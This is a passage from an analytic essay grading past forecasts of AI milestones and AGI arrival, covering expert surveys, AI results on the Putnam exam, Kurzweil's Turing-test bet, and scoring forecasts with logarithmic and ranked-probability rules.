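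Alexander's explanation is that people without a worked-out view choose a number of years that sounds sensible, whatever the current year. Saying "six years" conveys that a problem is hard but not hopeless, whether in 2016 or 2022. If the problem is solved in 2023, the people who said it in 2016 look brilliant and those who said it in 2022 look foolish, although both groups reasoned the same way.

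He checked this by comparing the two panels' dates. If researchers had kept predicting the same year, the dates would not have changed on average, and if they had kept predicting the same number of years ahead, the dates would have moved six years later. The median shift was three years, halfway between the two. The date for a two-legged robot that could win a 5 km race moved the full six years, from 2026 to 2032.

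The 2016 medians also support his account. Fifteen of the 32 tasks have a 50% date exactly ten years away, including assembling Lego, transcribing speech, writing a hit song and working out the physics of a virtual world. These tasks are unlikely to be equally difficult. All six tasks that AI achieved early came from this group, so researchers may have been saying "ten years" about anything they hadn't thought through.

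By 2022, the most common median forecast had halved to exactly five years, which was the median for sixteen tasks. The most distant task was 15 years away instead of 50. The researchers still favoured round numbers, but they had noticed that the field was speeding up. Respondents to a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues had also expected many of the milestones sooner than the 2016 panel had.

Some of the later dates were also reasonable responses to events. The 2016 panel expected AI to beat the best StarCraft players by 2020, so anyone who thought in 2022 that this still hadn't happened had to give a later date.

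### Six tasks in 2026

| Task | 2016 panel | 2022 panel | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | Reached by the end of 2025 on most readings |
| Prove theorems publishable in top journals | 2066 | 2037 | Partly reached, disputed |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | Not reached by June 2023, hard to judge |
| Fold laundry | 2021 | 2027 | Not reached by June 2023 |
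| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 2026 | 2032 | Not reached by June 2023 |
| Assemble any Lego set | 2026 | 2027 | Not reached by June 2023 |

Alexander used these medians. The combined curves in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* also include people who answered with probabilities, and they give about 2050 for the Putnam and 2059 for theorems.

The Putnam is a six-hour, twelve-problem exam for undergraduates in North America. According to the MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026), 4,335 students sat it in December 2025. The median score was 2 out of 120 and the best was 110. With the organisers' permission, the official jury also marked six sets of solutions that it knew AI had written. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the best set, from a DeepSeek model, earned 86%, or about 103 points, which would have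 placed it among the top three students.

Other systems have solved all twelve problems, but not under exam conditions. Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) reports that the company received the problems from a proctor as each half of the exam began. Its program solved eight, worth at most 80 points, within the exam time and the other four later. One proof took 518 minutes to generate, longer than the whole exam. The program writes its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders have to trust the company only about the timing and the lack of human help.

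*LEAP* (Kung, Song and colleagues, 2026) also reports Lean proofs of all twelve. Its results show how much depends on the software around a model. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every problem when it had to write a complete Lean proof in one go, even with 128 attempts at each. It solved them all when the team's software let it break a problem into smaller lemmas, check each one and reuse the successful ones.

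Earlier, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) had reported 118 points on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. But the developer chose the experts who marked the answers, and the exam had been public for almost a year.

With the same six hours and the same jury, a student still beat AI by about seven points in 2025. But the survey asked only whether a leading laboratory could manage the task within a year if it tried, and AI met that standard about 25 years before the date the 2016 panel predicted. The 2022 panel, whose other forecasts were poor, predicted a date only a year or two too late.

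The theorem milestone is more disputed because its full wording requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and also to come up with them. Kung and colleagues' system solved nine problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and the OpenAI model that disproved a conjecture about points on a plane clearly produced a publishable result, but people had chosen the questions in both cases.

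*Beyond Benchmarks* shows why "routinely" was also doubtful in the spring of 2026. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 74% of questions drawn from the abstracts of new research papers. When the testers altered statements from such abstracts to make them false, it still gave supposed proofs of 28% of them, and most other models did so for more than 80%. GPT-5.5 could produce a full Lean proof for only 17% of a set of research-level statements. Stronger models have come out since, so AI can now do at least this well. Even someone who thinks the milestone is unmet would find it hard to defend 2066, or the date of about 2045 implied by the 22-year estimate in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

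The bestseller prediction is hard to grade for a different reason. The survey's standard was a novel or short story "good enough" to make the New York Times list, but sales also depend on publicity and the author's name. A good AI novel might sell badly, and a poor one might sell well because people were curious. An author could also use AI heavily without telling anyone.

Alexander's summary describes AI folding laundry as well as the best humans, but the survey asked only for the quality and speed of the median clothing-shop employee. Both graders still thought AI had missed the 2021 date. The Lego question is also demanding, because the robot's hardware must not be specialised for the job.

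Both gradings date from early 2023, and robots have improved a lot since. The verdict on the race is the most likely to need changing, because running a known course doesn't require a robot to handle unfamiliar objects, as folding clothes or building with Lego does. Nine of the tasks Alexander marked as undone, including the race and the Lego sets, had a median date of 2026, so a new grading at the end of this year would test the 2016 panel much better than either of the 2023 gradings did.

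### Go and driverless cars

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom noted that Go programs had been improving by about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that rate continued. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years after the book came out. Bostrom's arithmetic was reasonable, but it assumed that programmers would keep using the same methods. DeepMind combined neural networks with self-play, and its program improved much faster than one rank a year.

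The 2016 survey began two months after AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, so its Go question was about a harder task, beating the best players after training on no more games than they had played. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games, and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million against itself. The median forecast was 2024, and the 2022 panel's was 2032. Bostrom's predicted date for AlphaGo's victory was eight years too late, but winning with as little practice as a human seems to be a separate problem, and few companies have a reason to work on it.

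Russell told Ford in 2018 that we would be lucky to have driverless cars within five years. By 2023, Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in parts of Phoenix and San Francisco, but nobody could buy a car that would drive itself to any destination. He was a little too pessimistic about driverless taxis and roughly right about cars for private buyers.

### Russell's missing breakthroughs

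Russell also gave Ford two tests for abilities that AI lacked. The first was to read a chemistry textbook and then solve real exam problems, with derivations. He would probably have accepted the 2025 Putnam results as evidence of this kind of reasoning, since the jury marked full written proofs. But the model had learned from an enormous amount of text, and nobody has shown that it could master a new subject from a single textbook, as a student does.

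He had said that breakthroughs like this had nothing to do with bigger datasets or faster machines. That looks mostly wrong for the first breakthrough, because language models improved greatly when companies trained larger ones on more text. New ideas also helped. Shao and colleagues found that a model rewarded for correct final answers still produced faulty proofs, so they trained a second model to look for errors in proofs and a third to check whether those errors were real. The proof-writing model then learned from their assessments. Even this method took a great deal of computing. It considered up to 64 proofs of a hard problem at once and ran 64 separate checks on each.

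Russell's second missing piece was planning over long periods by inventing layers of smaller steps. AI has made real but less complete progress on this. In Kung and colleagues' system, the model itself proposes the lemmas that divide up a proof, and abandons a plan if the lemmas are no easier than the original problem. This is close to what Russell described, although people designed the framework and a proof has a precise goal. Outside mathematics, OpenAI's research agents still needed frequent human help with longer tasks, and AI managers struggled to run a café. Russell gave no date for either piece, so we can't say whether he was early or late. His list of difficulties has held up better than his view that scale wouldn't help with them.

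### Kurzweil's bet

In 2002 Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029, with the money going to charity. Under the bet's rules, three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with the computer and with each of three people, and the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer must rank at least as high as two of the three people.

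The bet has three years left. Language models have passed shorter versions of the test, so Kurzweil looks far more likely to win than he did when Ford interviewed him. But two hours with a suspicious judge is harder than five minutes with a casual one, particularly if Ord is right about how often the best models blunder. If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about conversation, but the result won't show whether he was also right to expect human-level intelligence by 2029.

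### Why success on tasks need not carry over to AGI

Levermore warned that forecasters who are accurate over five years may not be accurate over forty, and he had found no evidence either way. Researchers can often estimate when AI will manage a near-term task by looking at prototypes and the latest results, but they had nothing comparable to look at for AGI in the 2060s.

The list also provides less evidence than 32 independent tasks would. ChatGPT completed five of them at once, so a forecaster who underestimated language models would have been wrong five times for one reason. The same mistake could easily have affected her AGI date, and correct guesses about poker and image recognition would not have shown that she had avoided it.

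AGI is also a combination of abilities, so the arithmetic for Russell's missing breakthroughs applies here. If AGI required twenty independent abilities, each with a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, the chance of having all of them by then would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A forecaster could therefore be well calibrated on each ability and still be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive.

The panel was wrong about the order in which abilities would arrive, so the Putnam and theorem results don't show that AGI will also arrive decades ahead of the 2016 forecast. The researchers apparently expected advanced mathematics to be one of the last things a machine would learn. Among those who named years, the median date for publishable theorems was 2066, ten years after the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), even though HLMI by definition includes proving theorems. Instead, models began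 producing new mathematics before they could reliably do much ordinary work.

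## Which forecasts count as well calibrated

Nobody can yet show that any of these authors was well or badly calibrated. AGI can arrive only once, so each forecaster has a single result, and in late 2026 people still disagree about whether it has happened. In September, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he personally thought "we're there". According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man gave a definition or a test, and no generally accepted test exists. Most of the authors also never published the probabilities needed to judge their calibration.

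It is still possible to work out how each forecast would look if AGI arrived in a particular year.

### What a passed 10% date shows

Respondents gave AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 in the 2012–13 poll and by 2025 in the 2016 survey. A well-calibrated 10% date should pass without the event nine times out of ten, so AGI's absence by those dates wouldn't make either forecast a failure.

The fact that AGI had not arrived by 2026 counts slightly against the 2012–13 poll. If probability is spread evenly between the published dates, the poll gave about a 19% chance of arrival by 2026 and the 2016 survey about 11%. The chance of non-arrival was therefore 81% under the poll and 89% under the survey, which favours the survey by only 1.1 to one. Anyone who still trusted the poll would now have to move all their probability to later years, which would shift its 50% date from 2040 to about 2048.

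### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery's *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005) says that such rules encourage careful and honest assessments. Waghmare and Ziegel's *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) traces the first clear statement of the idea to a 1956 paper by AI pioneer John McCarthy.

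The logarithmic score, which Metaculus uses, is one of these rules:

score = −log₂(the probability given to what actually happened)

Lower scores are better, and each extra point means the forecaster gave the outcome half as much probability. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80% chance of rain. If she says 80%, she scores 0.32 when it rains and 2.32 when it doesn't, so her expected score is 0.72. If she says 99% instead, she scores almost zero when it rains but 6.64 when it doesn't, and her expected score rises to 1.34. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets an infinite score.

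### Scores for the surveys

If probability is again spread evenly between the published dates, the 2012–13 poll implies about a 2.2% chance of AGI arriving in each year from 2022 to 2040 and 1.1% in each year from 2040 to 2075. The 2016 survey implies about a 1.1% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arriving in each year from 2025 to 2061. Ord's "one in two" over a century comes to 0.5% a year. For comparison, the last row shows a forecaster who knew nothing and in 2012 gave AGI a 1% chance of arriving in each of the next hundred years.

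| Forecast | Arrival in 2026, 2028 or 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | After 2100 or never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 poll, HLMI | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.3 or more |
| 2016 survey, HLMI | 6.5 | 6.5 | Probably 1.0 to 2.3 |
| 2016 survey, full automation of labour | 7.6 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Walsh's AI experts, 2017 | 7.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Ord, 2020 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 0.7 |
| 1% a year for a century | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.1 |

Scores in the last column are lower because that column covers a long period instead of a single year, so they can be compared only with one another.

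If AGI arrived in 2028, that would favour the 2012–13 poll over the 2016 survey by two to one, as would arrival in 2035 or in 2026, the year that Huang and Brockman would choose. Arrival in 2050 would hardly separate the two, and Walsh's experts would do best. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2100, the 2016 survey would do better than the poll. The poll left only a 10% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by 2075, while the survey left a 50% chance that it wouldn't arrive by 2061, though the survey's headline figures don't show how much of that 50% falls after 2100. According to Adamczewski, the combined HLMI forecast in the survey's 2023 round left 20% for the period after 2110. The 2016 forecast had a later 50% date, so it probably left at least as much.

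None of the surveys does much better than the know-nothing forecast. The largest advantage for an arrival by 2050 is just over one point, which is small for a poll of specialists. But the know-nothing forecast is also badly overconfident in ruling out AGI after 2112.

The two surveys also defined HLMI differently, and the weaker version of 2012–13 could arrive years before the strict one of 2016. This wouldn't necessarily change the scores, which would still be 5.5 and 6.5 if the weak version came in 2028 and the strict one in 2035. But respondents to the older poll were forecasting an easier event, which warranted earlier dates, so a better score would not prove that they were better forecasters.

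### How much of the score belongs to the analysts

The same survey answers can produce quite different scores depending on how they are combined. The original HLMI forecast from the 2023 survey reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. Adamczewski's pooled version, which also used medians instead of means, reached those levels in 2048, 2073 and 2103. If AGI arrives in 2035, the original forecast will have given that year 2.3 times as much probability as the pooled one, but if it arrives in 2050, the pooled forecast will have given that year 2.5 times as much as the original.

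Fitting curves to individual answers can cause larger errors. In one of the worst cases he found, a respondent gave a 90% chance of AGI within 150 years, and the fitted curve raised this to 99.98%. If AGI took longer than that, the respondent's own answer would score 3.3, but the fitted curve would score about 12. Such errors mostly disappear in the average, and he found that fitting made little difference to the overall results.

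Averaging also makes a survey's respondents look more accurate than they typically were. The middle half of the 2023 respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for full automation by 2048. If automation arrives by then, a respondent who said 1% scores 6.6 and one who said 60% scores 0.7, where lower is better. Their scores average 3.7, but their combined forecast of 30.5% scores 1.7. The logarithmic score of an average forecast is always at least as good as the average of the individual scores, so a survey can score respectably even if many of its respondents were badly wrong.

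### Kurzweil, Walsh and Brooks

A forecast that gives only a year can't get a useful logarithmic score. If it means the forecaster is certain of that year, the penalty is infinite unless AGI arrives that year. If it is a 50% date with no other probabilities given, it scores 1 whether AGI comes earlier or later, so no outcome could make its score worse.

Another proper rule, the continuous ranked probability score, gives credit for near misses. For each year, it takes the gap between the forecaster's probability that AGI has arrived and the truth, which is 0 before arrival and 1 afterwards. It squares these gaps and adds them up. If a forecaster names a single year, the total is the number of years by which the forecast missed.

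| Forecast | 2026 | 2028 | 2035 | 2050 | After 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2029 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 21 | 72 or more |
| Walsh, 2062 | 36 | 34 | 27 | 12 | 39 or more |
| Median of Ford's guesses, 2093 | 67 | 65 | 58 | 43 | 8 or more |
| Brooks, 2200 | 174 | 172 | 165 | 150 | Depends on the year |
| 2012–13 poll | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 | Depends on the year |

The poll's scores are calculated with its last 10% of probability spread evenly over the century after 2075. By this measure, Kurzweil scores much better than the poll if AGI arrives in 2028, the same if it arrives in 2035 and much worse if it arrives in 2050. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently however much data there is, so the choice of rule has to depend on the purpose. Counting years seems reasonable for planning, since a forecast that is one year out is nearly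 as useful as a perfect one, but it penalizes false certainty too lightly.

The table is slightly unfair to Kurzweil in the early scenarios. Armstrong and Sotala quote a passage in which he predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test "by 2029", so an event in 2026 would meet his deadline.

His score depends on how confident he was. Suppose, for illustration, that he had put 90% on the eleven years centred on 2029 and spread 5% over the century after 2034. His logarithmic score would be 3.6 for arrival in 2026 or 2028, nearly two points better than the poll's, but 11 for arrival in 2035, more than five points worse.

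### Ford's 18 guesses

Each year that Ford collected is one person's 50% date, so the years don't form a probability curve, even though they look like one when put in order. Four of the 18 people named 2040 or earlier, but that doesn't mean the group saw a 22% chance of AGI by 2040. If all 18 had said 2093, the years would form a single spike, even if each person thought their guess could be off by fifty years in either direction.

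If AGI arrives in 2028, all 18 forecasts will have been too late. If it arrives in 2035, 17 will have been too late, and if it arrives in 2050, 14 will have been. If it arrives after 2100, 11 will have been too early. Being wrong 18 times out of 18 would look terrible, but the forecasters knew each other's work and mostly shared the same doubts about deep learning, so their errors would be closer to one mistake than to 18 independent ones.

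### A verdict on each author

Bostrom does best, although he published no full forecast, because his correction to the 2012–13 poll carried little risk. Suppose he put 20% on HLMI arriving after 2075 or never, instead of the poll's 10%, and scaled down the earlier years to match. His score would be only 0.17 points worse than the poll's if HLMI arrived before 2075, and a full point better if it took longer.

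Ord stated a probability and a period, and told readers how unstable the survey results behind them were. Spreading his 50% evenly across the period is unfair to him, since he may have thought some decades much more likely than others. His estimate will look weak if AGI arrives by 2035 and good if it hasn't arrived by 2100. In 2026 he gave Wiblin something much closer to a full curve, but it can't be fairly compared with forecasts from 2012 because he had 14 more years of evidence.

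Russell's "say eighty years" can't be scored without assigning it a probability. If it means a 90% chance of AGI within eighty years, it works out to about 1.1% a year and scores as well as the 2016 survey for arrival before 2099. If it means a 50% chance, it works out to 0.6% a year and scores almost a point worse. His statement that the date was unpredictable was, in a loose sense, better calibrated than his number.

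Walsh had his experts' 10% and 90% dates as well as their median, enough for a proper forecast, but he put only the median, 2062, on the cover. The full forecast would look good if AGI arrived in 2050 and fairly poor if it arrived by 2035, while the date in the title would look wrong in both cases.

Kurzweil and Brooks took the largest risks. At most one of them can be close, and neither gave a range to show how uncertain he was. Hanson gave a separate horizon for brain emulations, which helps readers understand his reasoning, but he didn't say how likely each route was. His estimate of two to four centuries for AI written from scratch would be very hard to reconcile with its arrival by 2035.

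Tegmark, Shanahan and Brockman gave no forecasts that can be scored, so they shouldn't get credit for caution if AGI arrives late or for open-mindedness if it arrives early.

The best evidence of calibration comes from people who have answered many questions. According to Alexander, the forecaster Vasco Grilo checked 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and found that its forecasts clearly beat a simple rule based on how often such events had happened before. On the 56 questions about AI, the advantage was 0.88 points instead of 1.25. These results show that Metaculus beat a baseline, mostly on events a few months or a year away, and they don't reveal much about forecasts for 2050. No book author has a comparable record. Brooks has made many dated predictions, but without probabilities they can be checked only for accuracy, not calibration.

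### Being right for the wrong reason

If AGI arrives in 2029, Kurzweil will have predicted the year three decades in advance, arguing that computing would become cheap enough by then. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing such a model by imagining that history had differed in some way the model ignores. Suppose researchers had never discovered how much language models improve with size. Chips would still have become cheaper, so Kurzweil would still have said 2029, but few other people would now consider it plausible. He would deserve credit for seeing how much computing power mattered, but his accuracy about the exact year would depend heavily on a discovery that his argument took for granted.

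The 2012–13 respondents have a similar problem. Fewer than 40% of them named neural networks among the approaches likely to contribute most to AGI. If their dates turn out to be accurate, many of them will still have been wrong about how it would be achieved.

Russell and Brooks could be wrong about the date but partly right about the reason, since they thought AGI needed new ideas as well as more computing. But scale may help supply those ideas. Armstrong and Sotala used a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight that nobody could schedule. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved it, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026). If the proof survives checking, a system that owes much to scale will have helped produce the kind of insight that scale was not supposed to provide.

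Late forecasts could also turn out right by luck. A long international moratorium might delay AGI until 2100 and make Brooks's date look well judged, though he based it on missing algorithms, not politics. The surveys' HLMI forecasts might not count as wrong in that case, because they assumed that science would continue undisturbed.

### Hindsight and the choice of what to remember

Once an event has happened, the signs that pointed to it seem obvious and the others are easy to forget. If AGI arrives soon, readers will find it hard to believe that anyone doubted language models in 2018. Grading a forecast fairly means asking what a sensible person could have concluded from the evidence at the time, which is much more work than comparing the predicted year with the actual one.

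Each forecast should also be judged by the definition of AGI its author used, if the author gave one. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes AGI as a technical term whose meaning has slipped. Ethan Mollick, in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Anthropic's newest model "almost" AGI, but only for intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. Kurzweil's supporters could adopt that standard and claim he was right, while Brooks's supporters could say that AGI must include robots and has not yet arrived.

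The people who judge whether AGI has arrived often have a stake in the answer. Huang's company sells the chips, and Walsh's book has 2062 on the cover. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) quotes Walsh as saying he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and GPT-6 Astra couldn't. Walsh isn't disinterested, but he may well be right, and the reasons he gave had nothing to do with his book.

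An accurate forecast picked out after the event is also weak evidence of foresight, because a large set of guesses is likely to include one that is right by chance. Armstrong and Sotala examined 95 timelines. If 95 people picked years at random from the same century, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one landed within a year of the true date.

Müller and Bostrom reproduce the results of a survey that the AI researcher Donald Michie reported in 1973, in which 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 19% said fifty years, 17% said twenty, and 25% said more than fifty. (The published figures don't add up to 100%.) If AGI arrived in 2026, someone could make these forecasters look good by quoting only the fifty-year group, who would have been a few years out, or bad by quoting only the twenty-year group, who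 would have been more than thirty years out. An honest account would include both groups, along with the 25% who would have been right.

Alexander also warns that when people hear AI forecasts are unreliable, they correct them only in the direction they already favour. They blame hype if they expect AGI late, or timid experts if they expect it early. Researchers and forecasters have usually already considered both kinds of error, so a reader's quick correction is likely to make the forecast worse.

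### The best case for the early forecasters and for the late ones

Forecasters who expected AGI early can point out that events since 2018 have mostly moved other people's forecasts towards theirs. Hinton, Bengio and the surveys now give much earlier dates than they did, and AI has reached some mathematical milestones decades ahead of the 2016 panel's forecast. Even the enthusiasts who pulled the 2012–13 poll towards 2040 may prove more accurate than the rest of the field, despite their bias towards optimism, if the others were too pessimistic. These enthusiasts, the AGI conference group, gave about 2.2% to each year from 2022 to 2040, while the 100 most-cited researchers gave about 1.5% to each year from 2024 to 2050. Arrival in 2028 would therefore favour the enthusiasts' forecast by more than 1.4 to one.

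However, people have been forecasting AGI within a generation since the 1950s, and all the dates that came due before the present dispute were too early. Because someone who always predicts AGI soon will eventually be right, the early forecasters with the strongest claim to good calibration are those who explained in advance why this time was different and gave a range of dates.

The best argument for the late forecasts is that AGI still hasn't arrived by any strict definition. El Cronista reports that when Elon Musk wrote on 22 November that superintelligence was here, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Robotics has repeatedly advanced more slowly than researchers expected, and several of the surveys' definitions include physical work. Automating every occupation may take a very long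 time even if most office work takes only a few years. In that case, the 2138 date, now widely treated as an embarrassment, would be the most accurate forecast in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*.

But this argument supports late forecasts only if they were about when the last jobs would be automated. Ford's interviewees were answering a looser question about human-level AI, and many of their doubts concerned language, reasoning and learning from unlabelled data, where progress has been fast. Their dates could still prove right, but the case for them now depends more on the difficulty of robotics, reliability and long projects than on most of what they told Ford in 2018.
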